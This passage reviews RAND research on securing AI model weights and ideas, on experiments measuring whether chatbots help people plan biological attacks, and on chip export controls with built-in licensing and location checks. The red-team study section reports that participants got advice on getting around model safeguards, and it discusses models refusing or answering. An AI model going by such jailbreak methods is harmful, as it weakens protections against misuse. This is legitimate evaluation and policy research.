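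RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an SL5 facility for running trained models, designed to withstand the most advanced states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses connections that carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proof that the most important components behave as intended. It addresses a problem the 2024 study had left open, which was how a company could serve customers from a model under SL5 protection. However, it limits connectivity, and the operator cannot freely change the software. Labs change their software constantly, so the design suits a finished model better than one still under development.

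### Who should make companies comply

The 2024 study leaves companies to decide how much protection they need. But a company that spends more on security than its rivals may fall behind them, and part of the harm would fall on the public if a dangerous model were stolen. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They concluded that a working system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. Security gaps were more frequent where one of these was weak.

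They offer four approaches without choosing between them:

- Congress could pass a law that sets mandatory standards for high-risk developers. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect companies, arrange for government testers to attack their systems, and suspend operations in serious cases.
- The government could make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies.
- The industry could run its own certification program, with outside audits and a public list of certified companies.
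- Companies could regulate themselves with more government help, including shared intelligence, access to government testers, and vetting of employees.

Mitch and colleagues rate the law highest for security and compliance, but also consider it the heaviest burden on industry. They rate self-regulation lowest for security. Federal purchasing falls in between, but it affects only companies that want to sell to the government. Industry certification may get more willing cooperation, but its standards would probably be looser to attract members.

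These ratings are judgments drawn from other industries, and a thief can copy an AI company's main asset without removing it, which isn't true of a nuclear plant. Still, the ratings fit well with the 2024 study. Only the first approach includes explicit goals for keeping out states, and a company is unlikely to pay for SL4 or SL5 if its competitors don't have to. The help from the fourth approach would be useful under any of the others, because a company can't easily vet its employees as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can. Mitch and colleagues say the choice should depend on how dangerous one expects frontier AI to become, but their method probably can't determine that.

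### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

A rival could also steal the knowledge of how to build a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. These include ways of designing and training models, improving them after training, and running them efficiently. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

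Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they provide only that one model. Applying an insight takes chips, data and engineers, but it can improve every model built afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported competitive results with far less computing power than its American rivals, partly through better algorithms. DeepSeek's results are evidence that insights are valuable, not that the company stole any. Its costs are uncertain. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on its final training run, a figure that excludes earlier research, while analysts estimate that it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

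The defenses that work for weights depend on the weights' large size. A data limit that would make stealing a terabyte take 285 years would still let out roughly 65,000 words of plain text every hour, enough to explain almost any idea. Experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most important insights could leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Insights also exist in code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories, so a company can't confine them to a few servers as it can with weights.

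The team consulted 20 experts, ten of them in person at the workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. It identified 44 methods of attack in the same nine categories. Most come from the weights study, and six are specific to ideas, including drawing information out of people in conversation, recruiting former employees, and looking over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about people. They also thought that even amateurs could use some of the methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. The scores are rougher than those for weights, because experts answered yes or no and the team converted the totals to a five-point scale.

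Internal AI tools add a newer problem. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may show employees material they have no permission to see. AI agents that work on their own inside a lab make the problem larger, and RAND addresses them in its planning for AGI.

The team proposes five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker. The central principle is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and a divided network. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel, remote work and communication, and companies might need government support to implement them. Each insight level builds on the corresponding weight level,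 partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A company may still choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

The higher security levels look less practical for protecting ideas than for protecting weights. AI researchers learn from one another and change employers, and a lab that isolated its researchers might lose the people whose knowledge it wanted to protect. A secret may also be worth little after a few months if someone else discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a company should protect and which it should share. That limit is sensible, but it leaves the lab to judge in advance which ideas will matter.

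### Objections to the scale

The 2024 study found that no company can currently keep a determined state out of internet-connected systems, and some of its experts thought this would always be true. Defending against less capable attacks is still useful. Even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations at a time, so a lab that can stop OC4 operations forces an attacker to use scarce resources. This may also delay a theft until the model is less valuable.

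A more serious problem is that companies could treat the levels as a checklist. Nevo and colleagues define each level by a result, such as keeping out crime syndicates, and then list measures that they expect to produce it. A company could take every measure and still not achieve the result, since one forgotten copy of the weights may defeat the other measures. A company that claims to have "reached SL3" may therefore mean either that it has taken the measures or that its defenses would hold, which requires much more evidence. Nevo and colleagues say that the lists are not a standard, and from SL3 up they include demanding tests by outsiders. But even a good red team can't fully imitate a state that has years and a billion dollars to spend on an attack.

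Strict security also slows research, and the experts disagreed about how much. Some insisted that a lab limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on outgoing data, which some considered cheap and very effective and others useless and harmful. Strict security would also hinder some safety work. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers, needs full access to the weights and breaks the SL3 rules. Better interfaces, which still need to be built, could reduce this conflict.

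The scale does not apply to models whose weights the developer publishes. Other people and firms can then customize the model for themselves, according to NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department. Nevo and colleagues exclude such models because guarding one copy of a public file is pointless, and they say that developers should weigh the risks before releasing one. If a free model can do nearly everything that a guarded model can, even perfect security protects only the difference between them. Nevo and colleagues accept this, and include the availability of similar capabilities among the things a company should consider before it chooses a level. The value of SL4 or SL5 to the public therefore depends partly on which models other developers release openly.

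## Testing whether chatbots help plan biological attacks

Biological weapons are one of the dangers of AI that companies and governments mention most, and in 2023 RAND tested how much a chatbot would help someone who wanted to use one. Researchers had already collected alarming answers from chatbots, but these were weak evidence on their own, because the person asking might have found the same information with a search engine.

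The important measure is uplift, the extra success a person has at a harmful task with AI compared with without it. Nobody can attempt the same task for the first time twice, so experimenters usually divide similar people at random into two groups and give only one group the AI. If 10 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone and 15 in 100 succeed with the internet and a chatbot, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. A model with extensive knowledge can still provide no uplift, either because that knowledge is easy to find elsewhere or because advice can't help with the hard part of the task. Uplift also varies between people, since a trained biologist and a beginner struggle with different parts of the task.

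### The red-team study

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reported RAND's attempt to measure how much chatbots help attackers plan. Forty-five researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, played attackers in teams of three. The main experiment had 12 teams and four fictional scenarios, in which the attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group seeking attention for its cause, a faction trying to destabilize a region to help its political allies, and a private military company preparing the way for a state's military campaign.

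Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, one also had a language model that Mouton and colleagues call LLM A, and one had the internet and a second model, LLM B. They don't name the models, to avoid giving a misleading impression of any one product, but both were available in summer 2023. Each team was supposed to include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with a limit of 80 hours per member. They could not use the dark web, printed material or sources in languages other than English. Every team received a short introduction to AI assistants, with advice on getting around a model's safeguards.

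Eight judges scored the plans from 1 to 9, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. A score of 1 meant catastrophic flaws that made the plan unworkable, 5 meant several modest flaws, and 9 meant no flaws. Two judges worked at RAND and two were affiliated with Gryphon, the organizations whose staff had written the plans. The judges scored each plan independently and then met for two days. For each plan, the judge with the lowest score explained it first, then the judge with the highest, and after a discussion everyone scored the plan again.

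Mouton and colleagues combined the two feasibility scores into one viability score by taking the square root of their product. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, although both plans have an ordinary average of 3. This makes sense for a task where a failure on either side ruins the whole plan.

### What the scores were

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
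|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Plans from the eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than plans from the four teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). None of these differences is statistically significant.

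On the two halves of the score, teams with a chatbot did worse than teams without one on biology, by 0.75 points, and slightly better on operations, by 0.31. The result closest to showing uplift was a 0.88-point advantage on operations for teams using LLM A (p = 0.14). One result at that level is unremarkable among this many comparisons, and Mouton and colleagues found no clear evidence in the chat logs that the advantage came from the model.

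The logs and interviews give some idea of why the chatbots helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. One team said that LLM A "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the published literature. LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers, and one team thought the checking canceled out the benefit. Because the experiment tested the models with their safeguards in place, it can't show how the same models would have performed without them.

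No plan scored well enough to count as satisfactory, with or without AI. Mouton and colleagues compare this with the historical record, in which terrorists have rarely used biological weapons. A database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years includes 36 with a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths in those was zero. (They print the share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.017 percent.)

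RAND gave the third scenario to three extra teams, all with a chatbot. Two of them had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. These results suggest that the chatbot did not turn beginners into competent planners, but they do not show how much it helped, because no team of beginners worked with the internet alone.

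The third extra team had a lot of experience with language models but none in biology or operations, and it got the highest score of all, 5.24. This is weak evidence that skilled users can get much more out of a model, because the chat logs showed that the team relied little on the chatbot. Mouton and colleagues credit its score to diligent reading of academic papers, which they call a more reliable and perhaps more concerning source than a chatbot. The score may also be too high. The team started late, and only four judges scored its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A half-point reduction would have put the team second.

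### What a null result from 12 teams can rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Power increases with the number of teams and decreases when teams' scores vary a lot for reasons other than the effect being studied. Scores in this study varied a great deal, with teams using the same model on different scenarios differing by almost three points.

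The scores in the table allow a rough calculation. The range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, the 95% confidence interval, runs from a loss of about 1.25 points to a gain of about 0.8. A chatbot that improved the average plan by two points would almost certainly have shown up. One that improved it by half a point might easily have been missed:

- If the true benefit were 0.5 points, a study like this would find a significant difference about one time in six.
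- If it were 1 point, the study would find one about half the time.
- If it were 1.5 points, the study would find one about five times in six.

Mouton and colleagues say their sample could have detected a change of about 1 point. That is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant, but a study of this size would miss a real benefit that large about half the time. They estimate that confirming a difference as small as 0.22 would take ten times the sample, or about 120 teams, and the published scores suggest it would take even more.

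It is hard to say whether a missed half-point difference would matter, because nobody knows how a judge's score relates to a real attack's chance of success. At the low end of the scale, one point separates a plan that needs substantial revision from one that just needs more work.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack lies beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. They also write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and the data support this second statement much better than the first.

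### The interim report and the final one

RAND published an interim report in October 2023, three months before the final one, and the two left very different impressions. The interim report described the method and gave examples of the models' answers to the teams, but it had no scores to compare. RAND's publicity for it opened with the concern that AI could fill the knowledge gaps that had made past attacks fail, then gave examples of models answering people who posed as attackers. That same month, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological data. A reader could easily have concluded that RAND had shown chatbots helping terrorists.

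The final report includes similar examples, which Mouton and colleagues call "unfortunate" outputs. They reserve "harmful" for outputs that would give an attacker a substantial advantage, and they found none. The unfortunate outputs mostly repeated material already online, some of it on government public health pages.

*RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that its author had shared earlier claims about the danger in a newsletter and in private, so it seemed important to publicize the negative result too. This was a fair correction, and few people who pass on a warning later correct it. RAND could have prevented much of the confusion by holding back the examples until it had the comparison, since examples can't show uplift without a control group.

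### Objections to the study

The most common objection is that planning an attack is different from carrying one out. Mouton and colleagues raise it themselves, citing the AI researcher Andrew Ng's remark that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. Their judges scored documents, and no one did any laboratory work. Even if chatbots had improved the plans, an actual attack might have been no more likely, because the attackers could still have failed in the laboratory. A chatbot that adds little to a plan might also help a great deal later, for example by explaining why an experiment keeps failing.

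The second problem is the small number of teams, and differences between them make it worse. Mouton and colleagues think the members' backgrounds, skills and approaches probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and its low score may have made the chatbots look better by comparison. The researchers suggest that future studies use more teams with more uniform skills, give out baseline information in advance, and score plans more finely than the two broad categories allow.

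The study also covers only models available in summer 2023, with their safeguards in place. Mouton and colleagues did not test modified models or estimate how far the models were from being useful for planning an attack. The next generation might have been useful, or planning might have stayed too complex for AI for many years. AI has advanced so much since then that the result is now best used as a baseline and an example of method.

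### RAND's argument that newer models raise the risk

RAND published a much more alarming paper on December 31, 2025. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments are falsely reassuring because they rely on poor benchmarks and a mistaken idea about tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The idea they dispute is that if making a weapon depends on such skills, a chatbot that only produces text can't supply them.

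Brent and McKelvey responded with the case of a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training. They also reviewed efforts to write down, step by step, how scientists construct viruses. From these examples they listed "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a person or a model can describe in words. They held long conversations with three models from 2024 (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus in a laboratory. They concluded that models can already guide motivated users toward biological weapons.

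The conversations show that the models knew the procedure and would discuss it. They do not show uplift, because Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group using the internet alone, and nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory. Their evidence makes that comparison more important, because if scientists have already written the steps down, a determined person might learn them without a chatbot. The explosives case is only a partial analogy, since growing living material can go wrong in ways that following a chemical recipe does not.

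Still, Brent and McKelvey have a point when they argue that benchmarks overlook the help AI could give to people who already have some skill. Someone with partial training may need only a few answers to succeed. In the June 2025 preprint of the paper, they call for better benchmarks but say that the window for using them "may have already closed". Three sets of conversations are limited evidence for such a strong claim.

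RAND has published a research report that found no measurable effect and an expert insights paper that claims a serious one. The findings differ partly because the two publications cover different models and partly because of a disagreement about where attackers fail. Settling that disagreement requires laboratory experiments.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public experiment of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. RAND did not run or fund it, but Hong and colleagues thank four RAND employees for help with design and operations, including Ella Guest, a coauthor of the red-team study. Most of the authors work at Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one of the two senior authors is at METR. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, funded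 the experiment along with two philanthropies.

The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and chatbots. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and the materials were harmless. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the team had registered its main measure of success before the work started.

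Participants in the AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the experiment ended. This design avoids the main ambiguity in RAND's study, where it was hard to separate what LLM A couldn't do from what it refused to do.

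The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, so there was no sign that AI helped on this measure (p = 0.76). More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.

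The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a larger share succeeding at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the upper end of the range makes a very large effect unlikely for these people and these models.

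Specialists and practiced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that the results surprised many experts, who had expected a larger effect. The trial had more than four times as many people as RAND's 12 main teams, but the task was so hard that only nine of the 153 succeeded. This left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

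Growing cells was expected to be hard because it depends on practiced skill, yet more than half of the beginners managed it with the internet alone. This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that experts overrate tacit knowledge, though it also suggests that videos and written guides had already lowered the barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Beginners had much more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Part of the obstacle in that task was the quality of the written advice, which newer models may improve.

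Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. A motivated person with more practice might get more help. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and split the work into separate exercises. The trial is therefore much more informative about ordinary beginners using mid-2025 models than about skilled users or 2026 models.

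Chatbots help more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with language models outperformed both experts and beginners who had only the internet on tasks relevant to biosecurity. Together, the two experiments suggest that AI has made computer-based work easier to a much greater extent than laboratory work. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, likewise describes physical laboratory work as a significant constraint on what AI can do in biology.

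### RAND's tests of the models themselves

An experiment with people takes months, so most testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for the model alone. Benchmarks are cheap and quick to repeat, but they soon stop being useful. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models had rapidly reached the top scores on every publicly described benchmark for biological risk, including those meant to capture practical laboratory skill. Once every good model scores near the maximum, the benchmark can no longer show which is more capable. A high score also doesn't show that a beginner would succeed with the model's help.

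RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer help distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but a set of hard tasks still does. Recent gains were concentrated in these hard tasks. This is better evidence of rising capability than a higher average score would be, since gains on easy questions are weak evidence of new abilities. In theory, the hard tasks are also the most relevant to real risks, but their connection to real harm has not been established.

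Grading is another bottleneck, because experts have to read long answers. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried using software to grade laboratory instructions written by a language model. The model produced relevant instructions for common procedures, but the researchers said they needed to study the grader's accuracy more rigorously before drawing firm conclusions.

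Specialized biological software, which predicts or designs biological molecules and normally needs an expert to run it, poses a different risk from chatbots. RAND's risk index, made with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rates what such tools can do. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* whether an AI agent, a language model that can browse the web and run programs, could take the expert's place.

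Researchers tested seven leading models, some open and some closed. All seven could identify suitable tools for a stated function, and many scored close to 80%. Their accuracy dropped when they had to work out from a realistic scenario what kind of tool was needed. The agents could operate two real tools in simple exercises, but most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. The closed models frequently refused tasks that involved viruses or other risks, whereas open models have no external filter controlled by their developer.

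Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may help nonexperts use these tools and that more targeted testing is justified. Their caution is appropriate because their exercises covered only the first steps, and designing a molecule on a computer is still far from making one that works. In early 2026 RAND tested agents on part of the work in between, designing DNA that a laboratory machine could make. A University of Virginia commentary on that report is titled *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026).

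### Canary

Much of this testing is part of Canary, RAND's joint project with METR. METR studies whether AI systems can act on their own, while RAND mainly studies how people could misuse them. The Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the conference organization TED, raised the money for Canary. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts the funding at about $38 million, of which about $17 million supports METR's own work. Money from the same project also funded Lee and colleagues' study of biological tools.

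The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets the goal that by 2027 any new AI system should be able to go through rigorous safety tests before its release. When it was published, RAND and METR had already evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic. In RAND's *Canary*, Jason Matheny calls the project RAND's first to assess frontier systems "while still in development". Testing before release is valuable because a company can still change or withhold the model, but it requires developers to give outsiders access.

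Time is the harder constraint. The 2025 laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and two of the three companies released new models before it ended. Hong and colleagues published their results six months later. Companies are unlikely to delay every release for such a trial, so they will mostly test models before release with benchmarks and exercises with agents. Occasional trials with people could show how well those quick tests predict real uplift. So far the quick tests have predicted it poorly. Because the success rate in the 2025 trial was low, researchers need easier tasks, longer trials or many more participants to measure the relationship precisely.

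### Biological defenses that do not depend on the answer

Some of RAND's biological work would be useful whether or not chatbots provide uplift. CAST's research on mirror biology aims to prevent a danger that does not yet exist, and its proposals for pandemic resilience would help against a natural outbreak as well as an attack. In work closer to AI policy, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have done much more to evaluate the risk than to develop practical ways of reducing it, and they pick out seven strategies to develop first. A precise measurement of uplift may take a long time, and until then governments can justify preparations like these more easily than restrictions whose value depends on how large the uplift is.

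## Chip export controls and controls built into chips

Chip controls restrict the equipment a developer needs to build an AI model, whereas a laboratory can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge only after it has been built. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. RAND researchers have studied how the government could enforce these restrictions, whether features built into the chips could help enforce them, and how the rules affect the rest of the world. Lennart Heim, who wrote or co-wrote much of this research at RAND, thinks computing power is one of the few parts of AI that a government can realistically control.

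### Why compute is a lever for policy

A government that wants to steer AI could try to control data, algorithms, trained models or compute. The first three are information, which people can copy and send anywhere, but compute comes from physical chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the engineering behind proposals to govern compute through hardware. It gives three reasons to focus on compute, which also appear in Heim's work: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

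Training a large AI model is detectable because it takes many chips running hard for weeks and uses a lot of electricity. In cooperative data centers, software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested this software against a developer who disguises the work, and power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari also cites a game theory study from RAND that recommends combining this kind of detection with checks on customers' identities.

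Advanced chips are excludable because few companies can make them. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometers, and three companies dominated the most advanced production: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. The most advanced factories also need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A few governments can therefore block a buyer, which would be much harder if hundreds of firms made the chips.

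Compute can be measured because each chip has a known maximum number of operations per second. A regulator can count the chips in a building and estimate how large a model their owner could train. Governments have used similar counts to decide which training runs developers must report.

But the count measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Because algorithms keep improving, the same supply of chips can also do more each year. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models how this affects controls. As an AI capability gets cheaper to reproduce, more people and groups find it worth having, and enforcers may eventually be unable to keep it from the untrustworthy ones. On this view, controls on compute mostly delay the spread of a capability, and their value depends on what governments do with the extra time.

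### How the United States measures a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. It lists advanced AI chips under category 3A090 and decides which chips belong there mainly by their "total processing performance" (TPP).

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. To score a chip, BIS takes the maximum number of these multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, doubles it because each step is two operations, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Multiplying by the length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

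Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip from 2020, can do 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises this as 312 trillion operations a second because it counts the multiplication and the addition in each step separately.

TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 exceeds the main threshold of 4,800 by 4%. It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its score is the same.

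| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations a second, 16-bit | TPP | Position under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Above 4,800 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | Above 4,800 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Above 4,800 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Just under 2,400, where a lower band of controls begins |

BIS revised the test because Nvidia designed chips to fall just under its limits. The October 2022 version covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters and a density of about 6.0. Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP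 of 1,600 is over the limit if its density is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips that were each legal.

Nvidia then made the H20, which again fell below the thresholds. It had about 15% of the H100's processing power but could move data in and out of memory faster, which matters a great deal when a trained model is answering questions. TPP is a sound measure of arithmetic but does not capture this advantage. In April 2025 the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China.

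The thresholds also don't control what happens to a chip after it is sold. Ansari points out that the rules assume officials can check who is using a chip, notice when a middleman sends it on to China, and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power online. The rules provide no means of doing any of this.

### Chips that need permission to run

RAND's main proposal for closing this gap came in January 2024. In the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) studied two features that could limit how people use a chip after it is sold. Their stated purpose was to find technical solutions that could exempt chips from the 3A090 controls. A chip with reliable built-in limits might be safe to sell to buyers who could not otherwise have it, so the proposal could loosen export controls as well as tighten them.

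Under offline licensing, a chip needs a renewable license to run at full performance. The manufacturer or a regulator issues the license as a short digital file with a signature that only the issuer can produce. The chip checks the signature and counts its computation against the license's allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance until the owner obtains another license. The chip does not need an internet connection, because someone can load the file by hand, and a random number generated inside the chip can prevent the owner from reusing an old license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp wrote with Aidan O'Gara and others, compares licenses to temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computation. A smuggled chip would become nearly useless once its allowance ran out, whereas today it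 works for as long as the hardware lasts.

Much of this already exists in some form. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into it, checks at startup that its basic software is genuine, and can prove its identity to another computer. It also has counters that track operations, memory use and power. Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock later. The RAND paper's contribution was to combine these pieces into a tool for export control.

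The other mechanism, called Fixed Set, limits how many chips can work together. Developers train large models by splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Under Fixed Set, a chip could communicate at high speed only with a small group chosen in advance. BIS had asked for comment on restricting communication outside such a group to less than one gigabyte a second, compared with up to 900 for the connections between H100s. A hospital or university could still run models on its group of chips, but nobody could combine many groups into a cluster to train a frontier model.

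Neither feature would add much to the cost of making a chip. One later design for an off-switch spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Development time is a larger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and that the mechanisms would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the work started in late 2026, the mechanisms would come into wide use between about 2032 and 2034.

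*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a follow-up by James Petrie, was more optimistic. It described a minimal version of offline licensing that a software update could add to existing chips within a year, if the chips had certain common security features. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware off-switches as needing research. Petrie may well have been right about the technical work, but the government has not required the feature and chipmakers have little reason to add it voluntarily.

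Licensing could fail in several ways. The counters on today's chips are for debugging, and an owner may be able to alter them through the chip's own software. The owner also has the chip for years and can probe it physically. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's protected processing areas with less access. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could license every chip in the world. Ansari argues that the realistic standard is for tampering to leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections, because no chip can resist a determined state forever. That standard works only if inspectors can sometimes examine the chips, which China is unlikely to allow. Licensing is therefore better suited to exports to third countries, where the main concern is resale, than to direct sales to a rival state.

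Fixed Set has a different weakness, which is that researchers are finding ways to train models on chips with slow connections. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on computers spread across continents. Those models are small by frontier standards, so the limit might still hold back the largest training runs for some time. But nobody has published an analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training without affecting ordinary scientific computing. Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative.

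Other researchers reached similar ideas at about the same time. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip if it lacked up-to-date software or a valid license. The similarity is a reason to take the approach seriously, though the field is small and its members know one another's work.

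### Checking where a chip is

A simpler feature would report a chip's location without limiting its performance. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometers. If a company said its chips were in Singapore but they were actually in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, their replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds.

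An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away or hide its position, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. Fast private cables can still help a smuggler, because ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes and the server has to allow for some delay. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could have a different machine in Singapore answer for it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method also cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. They propose a central registry of chips and a dense network of servers near the places where diversion is most likely.

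Location checks cost little, though two accounts of the same study give different figures. Ansari reports a total of less than $1 million over several years, whereas Avellar and Grunewald report under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even $12.5 million a year is about the price of a few hundred advanced chips.

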